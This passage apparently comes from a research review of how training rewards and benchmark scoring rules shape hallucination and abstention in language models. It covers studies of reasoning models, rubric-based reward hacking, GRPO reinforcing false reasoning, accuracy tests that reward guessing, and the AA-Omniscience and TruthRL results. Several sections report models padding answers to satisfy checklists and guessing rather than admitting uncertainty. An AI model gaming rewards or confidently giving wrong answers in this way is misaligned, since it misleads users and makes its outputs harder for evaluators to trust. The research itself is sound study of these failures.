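FSPO also did better on HaluEval than ordinary GRPO, which Li and Ng ran on the same model and data. This is stronger evidence about rewards than any of the six pairs, because only the method of rewarding the model differs. The two methods produced responses of similar length, so the model probably didn't improve just by saying less, although nobody counted its claims.

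### A study that found the opposite for some models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They grouped twelve pairs of models, each a reasoning model and a comparison model, by how developers trained the reasoning model. They then measured accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of short factual questions. The table shows the range of accuracy changes from comparison model to reasoning model, in percentage points.

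| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only (distillation) | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that training a model first to imitate examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. R1 is among the models that improved, with an accuracy of 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for V3.

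The evidence for the full sequence is thin. One of the four pairs compares Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning switched on and off. Because the training is the same on both sides, that comparison measures the effect of reasoning before answering. For two other pairs, Yao and colleagues used a related chat model instead of the model that training started from, because one starting model was unpublished and R1's was too costly for them to run. In the remaining pair, the gain was 0.6 points on SimpleQA, or about 26 of 4,326 questions, and a more substantial 2.7 points on TriviaQA.

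The three models trained only with reinforcement learning allow a cleaner comparison, because Yao and colleagues tested each one against its actual starting model. Accuracy fell in five of the six results, but lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more false claims. One of these models, DeepMath-Zero, often repeated the same faulty thought until it ran out of space and gave no answer, which is the opposite of being assertive. Such loops appeared in 14.7% of its failures on TriviaQA, or about 10% of all the questions. Its accuracy fell by 20 points, so loops may account for up to half of the drop.

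Yao and colleagues also ran a consistency test like the one Wei and colleagues had used on o1-preview, asking each TriviaQA question ten times. The average gap between consistency and accuracy shrank slightly, from 0.146 to 0.120, for a model trained with the full sequence, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero. If this pattern holds more widely, consistency becomes a poorer guide to when models like DeepMath-Zero should abstain.

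They also claim that models trained with only one of the stages lose information about their own uncertainty. They trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right, and report that the predictions became worse. But nine of the ten published prediction scores are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies, including a score of 15.5% on a yes-or-no task where guessing should give about 50%. This looks like a copying error, and the claim needs new figures before anyone relies on it.

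### How both findings can hold

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear in all three studies. R1 was less precise than V3 in long answers and less truthful on Li and Ng's tests, but more accurate on short factual questions. These results are compatible because accuracy on short questions is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so wrong answers and abstentions count the same. If V3 abstained on 20% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 on 5%, the published accuracies would mean that V3 was wrong on 56% of the questions and R1 on about 67%. R1 would then be more accurate and also more often wrong, as o3 was compared with o1. Yao and colleagues give no abstention rates, so their results don't show whether this happened.

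Long reasoning may also affect the two kinds of question differently. It gives a model more chances to recall a single fact, which helps on a quiz. A long answer requires dozens of facts, and better recall doesn't help the model choose which ones to leave out. Distilled models did worse in both studies, so most of the disagreement between the studies is about R1 and the few models trained like it.

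None of these pairs can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 is a finished chat model with its own training in how to answer, not the model DeepSeek started from when it trained R1, so a difference between V3 and R1 may come from either model's training. The reasoning models also write out their thoughts before answering, so part of the difference may come from the extra text rather than a lasting change in the model. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the type of training is also correlated with the type of project. Large companies use the full sequence for their main models, while the models trained only with reinforcement learning are mostly experiments aimed at mathematics. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no models themselves and call for experiments with stricter controls.

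Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, looked for comparisons that start from one model, change a single specified thing, and show reasoning improving while factual reliability declines. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard. They note that data, rewards and training methods change together in studies of released models, and that error rates for long and short answers are not directly comparable. They also stress that the lack of proof doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also describes the effect of the full sequence as debated.

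### Following one model through a training run

A better method is to save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a single run of reinforcement learning and test each one, because all the checkpoints share the same starting model and earlier training. Two studies from 2026 did this, though neither followed a model like R1 or QwQ through training on mathematics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, a checklist of items, and the reward depended on which items a language model judged the answer to satisfy. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose. Reinforcement learning caused the increase in claims, since no imitation stage came between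 the first and last checkpoints.

The checklists help explain why, because about 90% of their weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a list of symptoms, and under 9% to items that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the model satisfied more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Judges without them preferred the original on 78%, and rated the trained model as more complete but less factually correct.

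Mahmoud and colleagues then compared checkpoints on the same question. Answers that satisfied more of the items that reward content tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of incorrect claims was unrelated (−0.01). A model can therefore earn more reward and make more errors by saying more, without becoming less accurate per claim. They caution that these correlations don't prove that the checklists caused the growth in claims, and they ran each configuration only once. Whether answers grow or shrink depends on the reward, since *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes early runs with a facts-only reward in which answers became much shorter within a few steps.

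Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked individual false statements instead of counting claims. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. A model may write something false in its reasoning, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona, and still reach the right answer. The reward then makes the whole response more likely, including the false sentence. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so training can often reinforce false statements in this way.

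For each multiple-choice question, the researchers took a false statement from a response whose answer was correct and made it one of the options. They gave these questions to eight checkpoints and compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the reward. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions the models never trained on. The increase was almost the same when the model had immediately corrected itself, because the reward covers both the mistake and the correction.

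The effect was strongest on hard questions, which may be due to how GRPO scales rewards. The usual version divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If one answer in eight is correct, its adjustment is about 2.6, but if seven are correct, each gets about 0.4. False statements in a rare correct answer are therefore reinforced much more strongly. This fits Li and Ng's point that the reward ignores the reasoning, and FSPO would penalise such statements. But Atmakuru and Goyal warn that punishing every false statement could also stop a model from trying out ideas and rejecting them, which helps it in mathematics. Their work also casts some doubt on Li and Ng's argument about entropy. They included the untrained questions partly because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's choices in general, rather than make them more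 random.

In a further test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice and a form of abstention. After training with the reward, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to commit to a false claim, at least in a multiple-choice test. However, they found no consistent change for questions outside the training set. The models became more likely to choose particular false answers, but there was no sign in this test that they became more likely to make claims in general.

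## Closed-book tests and the scoring rules that make guessing pay

In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, the reward reinforced particular false statements because they appeared in successful responses. Rewards can also affect, in a simpler way, whether a model answers or abstains. This effect is easiest to study with closed-book tests, in which a model answers short questions from memory, without a search tool. The model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain, and the test's designer decides how many points each outcome is worth.

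### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts c points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average if it answers. Answering beats abstaining when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which is the same as p > c/(1 + c).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. The last two columns of the table show the average score for answering when the chance of being right is 30% and when it is 80%.

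| Penalty c | Break-even confidence | Score at 30% | Score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 |

A penalty of 0 is ordinary accuracy scoring, where even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1, the result is the net score, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

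Giving credit for abstentions raises the break-even confidence, as penalising errors does. If an abstention earns *a* points, the break-even confidence is (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). A test that gives half a point for "I don't know" and deducts nothing for errors therefore has a break-even confidence of 50%, the same as the net score.

The same algebra can be used to compare two models. If a more assertive model gets R more questions right than another and W more wrong, it scores higher when R > cW. Equivalently, it scores higher when its marginal precision, R/(R + W), is above the test's break-even confidence, c/(1 + c).

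### Re-scoring o1 and o3

The table shows PersonQA scores, in points per 100 questions, for o1 (47% right, 16% wrong) and o3 (59% right, 33% wrong), recalculated under four penalties.

| Penalty c | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 47 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 42.5 |
| 1 (net score) | 31 | 26 |
| 3 | −1 | −40 |

The ranking of o3 and o1 reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 12/17, or about 0.7. The break-even confidence at that penalty is 41%, which is o3's marginal precision on this test. If OpenAI's hallucination rate is a share of attempts instead of all questions, the ranking reverses at about 0.6. It reverses at about 0.3 when o3 is compared with the December 2024 version of o1, and at about the same penalty on SimpleQA. In every case, o3 has the higher accuracy and o1 has the higher net score.

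Under a heavy penalty, a model that declines every question can outscore one that knows some of the answers. With a penalty of 3, for example, both models score below zero on PersonQA, while declining every question would score zero.

A much smaller penalty reverses the ranking in an example from OpenAI. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. o4-mini's accuracy is 2 points higher, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer.

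### The argument that accuracy tests teach guessing

Most well-known tests don't penalize wrong answers. In the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three co-authors from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this is largely why finished models still guess.

Kalai and colleagues first explain why a model gives wrong answers at all. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a model to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Suppose someone then used this model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones by the probability it assigns to each. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no way to sort statements about birthdays it never saw. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the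 model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but accuracy scoring discourages this. A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on every accuracy test than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, including SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Some of the other tests also use language models to grade answers, and these models occasionally accept a wrong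 but confident answer.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes a test-taker that tries to maximise its score. Whether real models guess for this reason depends on what developers do with the scores. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and that leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess. The paper does not measure that influence. It seems limited, since OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini often abstained even though accuracy tests were just as dominant then.

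#### Stating the threshold in the question

The proposed remedy is to add a sentence to each question telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the break-even formula solved for c, so it is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Candidates for several national exams in India are told about the penalties for wrong answers, which the American SAT also once had.

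Hallucination researchers have penalised wrong answers before, but mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best when the penalty is unstated, because a higher penalty requires a more cautious model to score best. If the question states a confidence threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above it, which they call behavioural calibration. A tester could check for this by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

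Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties in the main tests, because a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of accuracy tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a prominent ranking of AI models, has gone part of the way. It removed MMLU-Pro from its main index and added a test that penalises errors, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that this test is still one of the nine in the November 2026 version of the index. However, Kalai and colleagues had proposed rescoring accuracy tests, and the company replaced one instead.

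#### Objections

Any particular threshold is arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that grading can still be objective if the question states the threshold, even if the tester picked it at random.

Models can increasingly look facts up, which reduces errors, but an accuracy test still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

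The scheme treats all errors as equally bad, so a date that is one day off is penalized as heavily as an invented person. The authors call their three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as an improvement on two. The scheme has the same weakness with long answers, since it counts a biography of forty claims as an error whether one claim is false or twelve are. The authors say that counting the errors would be more natural, but they don't develop a scoring rule for it.

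A more practical difficulty is that a stated threshold tests whether a model follows an instruction. Users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on the test and still guess in conversation. Models also don't reliably follow such instructions. In an example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

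### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis added its own test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which are based on academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. The main result is an index from −100 to 100, the net score per 100 questions. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or declines every question, so the break-even confidence for answering is 50%.

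When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Their scores were similar, but Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while those from OpenAI and xAI owed their scores more to high accuracy.

Models improved quickly, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly.

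The published hallucination rate looks much worse than 22% because it has an unusual denominator. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Multiplying the rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. The table gives three versions of the hallucination rate for the same results. The published figures are the first two columns for o1 and o3, along with Fable 5.1's 68% and Carbon's 11%. The rest are calculated from published figures, counting partial answers as unattempted.

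| Model and test | Right answers | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |

About three quarters of Fable 5.1's answers are right. The last figure covers only the 32% of questions it failed to answer correctly. On about two thirds of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part.

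This denominator shows how often a model admits ignorance when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to how many false answers a user will see. Two models could each be wrong on 20% of the questions. If one is right on 30% and abstains on 50%, its rate is 20/70, or 29%. If the other is right on 78% and abstains on 2%, its rate is 20/22, or 91%. The second model has a much higher rate, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers and knows far more.

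Real models also rank differently on the index and on this rate. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, came first on both the index and accuracy but only 15th on this rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but is not among the top three on the index. To score below 46 with so few errors, it would have to answer fewer than about half of the questions correctly.

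Carbon and Fable 5.1 show the same pattern as o1 and o3. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong, a marginal precision of roughly 35%. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks first on accuracy, but Carbon ranks first under any penalty above about 0.5 per wrong answer. The two models come from different companies, so the gap can't be attributed to any one training method.

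The hallucination rates that companies publish may measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours as OpenAI revised its launch announcement, and that the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Astra's 2% is not comparable with Fable 5.1's 69%, because the two rates come from different measurements.

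### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic uses the public part of AA-Omniscience to test its models. Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on the public and private questions.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the index's scale. This is slightly lower than the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the difference is within the error bars. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers. OpenAI reported a larger change of the same kind between o1 and o3.

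Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 declined only 2% of the questions. Together with the net score, that implies it answered about 77% correctly and 20% incorrectly. The score can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 46, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed the easy questions. Its tests of Fable also allow for a fallback, in which a safeguard passes some requests to a less capable model.

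If a model attempts more questions and its net score stays the same, half of the net increase in attempts must be right answers. Mythos 5.1's score fell slightly, so the estimate of its marginal precision is a little below 50%. The error bars allow a figure above or below 50%, especially if the rise in attempts was small. Its extra answers were probably still more accurate than o3's, whose marginal precision was about 41% on PersonQA and 22% on SimpleQA.

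Mowshowitz attributes the lack of improvement to overconfidence. He may be right, but a model could also answer 98% of the questions by guessing when its confidence is low. Counts of right and wrong answers can't distinguish these explanations, but a test that recorded the model's confidence in each answer could. It would also show whether abstaining more often would have raised the score. The card doesn't link the change to reinforcement learning either, since it compares two finished models.

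### The scoring rule as a training reward

To find out whether a scoring rule changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to train the same model under different rules. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (This is a third Wei, who led neither SAFE nor SimpleQA.) They trained both models with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared two rewards:

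- **Two-way reward.** A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, including "I don't know".
- **Three-way reward.** A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

The two-way reward gives an abstention the same score as an error, so the break-even confidence is 0%, as in an accuracy test. Under the three-way reward, it is 50%.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average three-way reward is (2 − 4)/8, or −0.25. An abstention earns 0, which is above average, so training makes abstaining on that question more likely. The average two-way reward is (2 − 6)/8, or −0.5. An abstention earns −1, which is below average, so training makes abstaining less likely.

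The three-way reward reinforces abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which is the 50% rule again. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing both an abstention and a correct answer discourages abstention. By their formula, that is true only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, though abstention did become less common in these groups overall.

The table shows results for Llama on CRAG without access to documents. It includes two forms of imitation. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers. In the second, R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know".

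| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | −4.4 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | −42.1 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | −13.7 |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | −14.5 |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 22.4 |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention. Llama answered an additional 15.4% of the questions after training, and about 18% of the net gain in answers was correct. Compared with the three-way model, the two-way model answered an additional 45% of the questions but got only an additional 4.1% right, a marginal precision of 9%. Because it got more questions right, a developer who looked only at accuracy would still choose the two-way model.

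The starting model, the questions and the algorithm were the same for both rewards, so this is direct evidence that the scoring rule can change how readily a model answers. It supports Transluce's hypothesis that rewarding only correct answers favours guessing. Training other than reinforcement learning can have this effect too, since imitating correct answers removed abstention and made the model less accurate. Amatya and colleagues found that imitation had a similar effect.

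The three-way reward can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its share of right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. Llama's share of right answers fell less, from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. When the models could read retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, so the reward did more than make it decline to answer.

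The models also did not learn to apply the 50% rule everywhere. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, Llama without documents got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong after three-way training. Only about a third of its answers were right, and it would have scored higher by declining every question. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Wei and colleagues' three-way model abstained on 2.7% of the problems, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%.

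#### Changing the value of an abstention

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The formula (a + c)/(1 + c) gives the break-even confidence for each. These results are for CRAG with documents, and the accuracy column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
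|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The attempt rate moves as the formula predicts, and the formula also predicts how accurate the extra answers should be. Answers worth giving at a break-even confidence of 50% but not at 75% should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. Moving from the bottom row to the middle one adds 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 of wrong ones, a marginal precision of 63%, within the predicted range. The next step up should add answers that are right between 25% and 50% of the time, but it adds 1.1 points of right answers and 7.5 of wrong ones, a marginal precision of 13%. With a penalty for abstaining, Llama answered many questions that it should still have declined.

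Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. That conclusion depends partly on their main measure, the net score, which also gives 0 for an abstention. If the test gave 0.5 for an abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would score about 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. If it gave −0.5, the model trained with 0 would still score higher than the one trained with −0.5, at 25.2 against 23.1.

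They also tried giving 1 point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Adding this to the two-way reward raised Llama's average net score with documents from 4.5 to 11.7, but adding it to the three-way reward lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the score fell because the list of unknown questions was fixed at the start, while the model's knowledge changed during training. The three-way reward already uses a more current estimate of what the model can answer, based on a group of fresh answers.

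The experiment covers short questions and models far smaller than o3 or Mythos 5.1. It also relies on a language model to grade the answers, though the three-way model's share of wrong answers on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2% with three different graders. Designing rewards for long answers raises further problems, because a model can add or drop individual claims.

### No credit for a hedged answer

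A model that is 45% sure a bridge opened in 1912 could usefully say "possibly 1912, but check". Under the net score, though, it does best to say "I don't know", just as it would if it were 5% sure. At 55%, it does best to give the date, and it gains nothing by adding that it is unsure. A grader has to count the hedged reply either as an answer, with no credit for the warning, or as an abstention, with no credit for a correct date.

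Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can signal uncertainty in other ways, such as omitting details or asking a question. A reply such as "sometime in autumn" may be true and useful when the exact date is unknown. Their formula doesn't cover these replies, although OpenAI calls for partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty in its summary of the paper.

A scoring rule that gives credit for hedging on wrong answers must also deduct points for hedging on correct ones. If the word "probably" reduced the penalty for an error without lowering the score for a correct answer, a model would learn to add it to every answer. One standard method is to have the model state a probability q with its answer, then deduct (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average deduction is smallest when q equals the model's real chance of being right, p, so a model loses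 more points on average if it overstates or understates its confidence.

If a correct answer also earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0 before the deduction, a model that accurately reports its chance p of being correct scores p² on average. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so answering beats an abstention worth 0. A model trained this way could attempt every question and still report its uncertainty accurately. It might also write sentences like the one Kalai and colleagues warn against, in which the speaker is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

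## One model trained on five versions of a factuality reward

The TruthRL experiments varied the reward for abstaining on short questions. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, made a similar comparison for long answers. They trained five copies of the same model, each with a different version of a factuality reward, and counted the supported and unsupported claims each one made. The runs used the same questions and algorithm, so any difference between them should come from the reward or from chance. This is the closest thing so far to a controlled experiment on the number of claims a model makes.

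### The training set-up

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 questions written by Llama 4, a larger Meta model. They showed Llama 4 real questions from chatbot users and questions that require factual detail, so that the new ones would resemble both. The new questions include what a DNS resolver does in a computer network and how a credit card company calculates interest.

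The supervised stage used about 3,000 of the questions. Llama wrote ten answers to each, reasoning before every answer, and was then trained to imitate the answer with the highest factual precision. Two hand-written examples showed it what the reasoning should look like. In one, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the writer thinks the rally began at around 7:30 pm but isn't sure, and so leaves the time out. Even before reinforcement learning began, then, Llama had been shown an example of leaving out doubtful details.

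Chen and colleagues used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, which compared each answer's reward with the average for a group of four. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, which weakens the penalty per word when a bad answer is long. Dr. GRPO omits this division, which removes one reason for answers to grow longer regardless of what the reward is.

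Their checker was a faster version of VeriScore. The original took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow when every training step needs new scores. The new version takes under five seconds because it extracts claims from all the sentences at once and checks them in parallel. For the final tests they used the original, which uses different models to extract and check claims. This lowers the risk that Llama had only learned the quirks of one checker. However, both versions give credit for any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question.

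### The reward formula

The reward for an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third, J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original Llama model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 regardless of its content.

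The judge is the original Llama, which writes its own answer, compares it with the trained model's, and picks the better one. It is instructed not to verify facts or let length influence its choice. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning don't lower the reward.

In the reward, λ is the weight on detail and μ is the weight on the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1 whenever they included the judge. In an answer with 40 claims, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one adds 1/41, or about 0.024, to the reward. Winning the judge's verdict therefore adds about as much as correcting four claims.

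The table shows how λ can change which answers training reinforces. It uses an invented group of four answers and leaves out the judge. Each figure is the answer's reward minus the group's average.

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 15 supported | +0.075 | +0.064 |
| 40 claims, 29 supported | +0.068 | +0.120 |
| 10 claims, 6 supported | −0.093 | −0.188 |
| 50 claims, 30 supported | −0.051 | +0.004 |

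Training reinforces the 20-claim answer most without the detail term, and the 40-claim answer most when λ is 0.1. Setting λ to 0.1 also moves the answer with 20 unsupported claims from below the average to just above it.

### When one more claim pays

Suppose an answer has T claims, F of them supported, and the model considers adding another that has probability p of being supported. Write r for the current first term, F/(T + 1). After the addition, its expected value is (F + p)/(T + 2), a change of

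(p − r)/(T + 2).

Without the other two terms, adding the claim therefore raises the expected reward only if p is greater than r, so removing a claim whose p is below r also raises the expected reward.

The detail term lowers this bar. One more supported claim increases log(1 + F) by about 1/(1 + F), so the expected gain is about λp/(1 + F). Adding the two changes and solving for p gives a bar of about

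r / (1 + λ(T + 2)/(1 + F)).

This calculation leaves out the judge, because there is no formula for when one more claim would change the verdict. The table shows the threshold for three answers with 40 claims each.

| Supported claims | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 29 of 40 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 38 of 40 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A λ of 0.01 hardly matters for a single claim, while 0.1 makes noticeably weaker claims worth adding.

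The confidence a claim needs to improve the score depends on the rest of the answer, whereas on a short-answer test it is fixed. If 10 of 40 claims are supported, adding a claim with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score. Guesses are therefore most likely to increase the reward on questions where the model is already doing badly. The required confidence rises as the answer improves, so a model can't keep raising its score with weak guesses.

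Even with λ at 0, the formula slightly favours making more claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that F/(T + 1) rises with the number of claims if precision stays the same. In the middle row, for example, precision is 29/40, or 0.725, and the bar is 0.707, so a claim of average reliability just clears it. At this length, though, such a claim would add only about 0.0004 to F/(T + 1).

Training follows these thresholds only roughly because GRPO gives a single reward to the whole answer. A poor claim can therefore become more likely when the claims around it are good.

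### The five runs

Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on the same six sets of questions they had used to compare QwQ and R1 with their chat counterparts. The table gives averages over the six sets. Total claims are calculated as supported plus unsupported claims. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original Llama's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Total | Win rate |
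|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 45.7% |

The published precision is an average over answers, so it differs from the supported total divided by the overall total.

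With precision as the only reward, the model made about five fewer claims per answer than the original Llama. Unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims rose by 6.5. Despite this clear gain in factual accuracy, GPT-4o preferred the original's answers more than half the time.

Adding a small reward for detail produced 8.7 more claims, of which 8.3 were supported. That is a marginal precision of about 95%, far above the precision of the answers the model was already giving. A reward for detail should lead the model to add claims it is less certain of, so an increase in both precision and volume is suspicious. The win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest of the five. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

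Replacing the detail term with the judge gave almost the same counts as precision alone (39.8 total claims against 40.1) but raised the win rate by 11 points. The judge seems to have changed what the claims were about without changing how many there were. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model.

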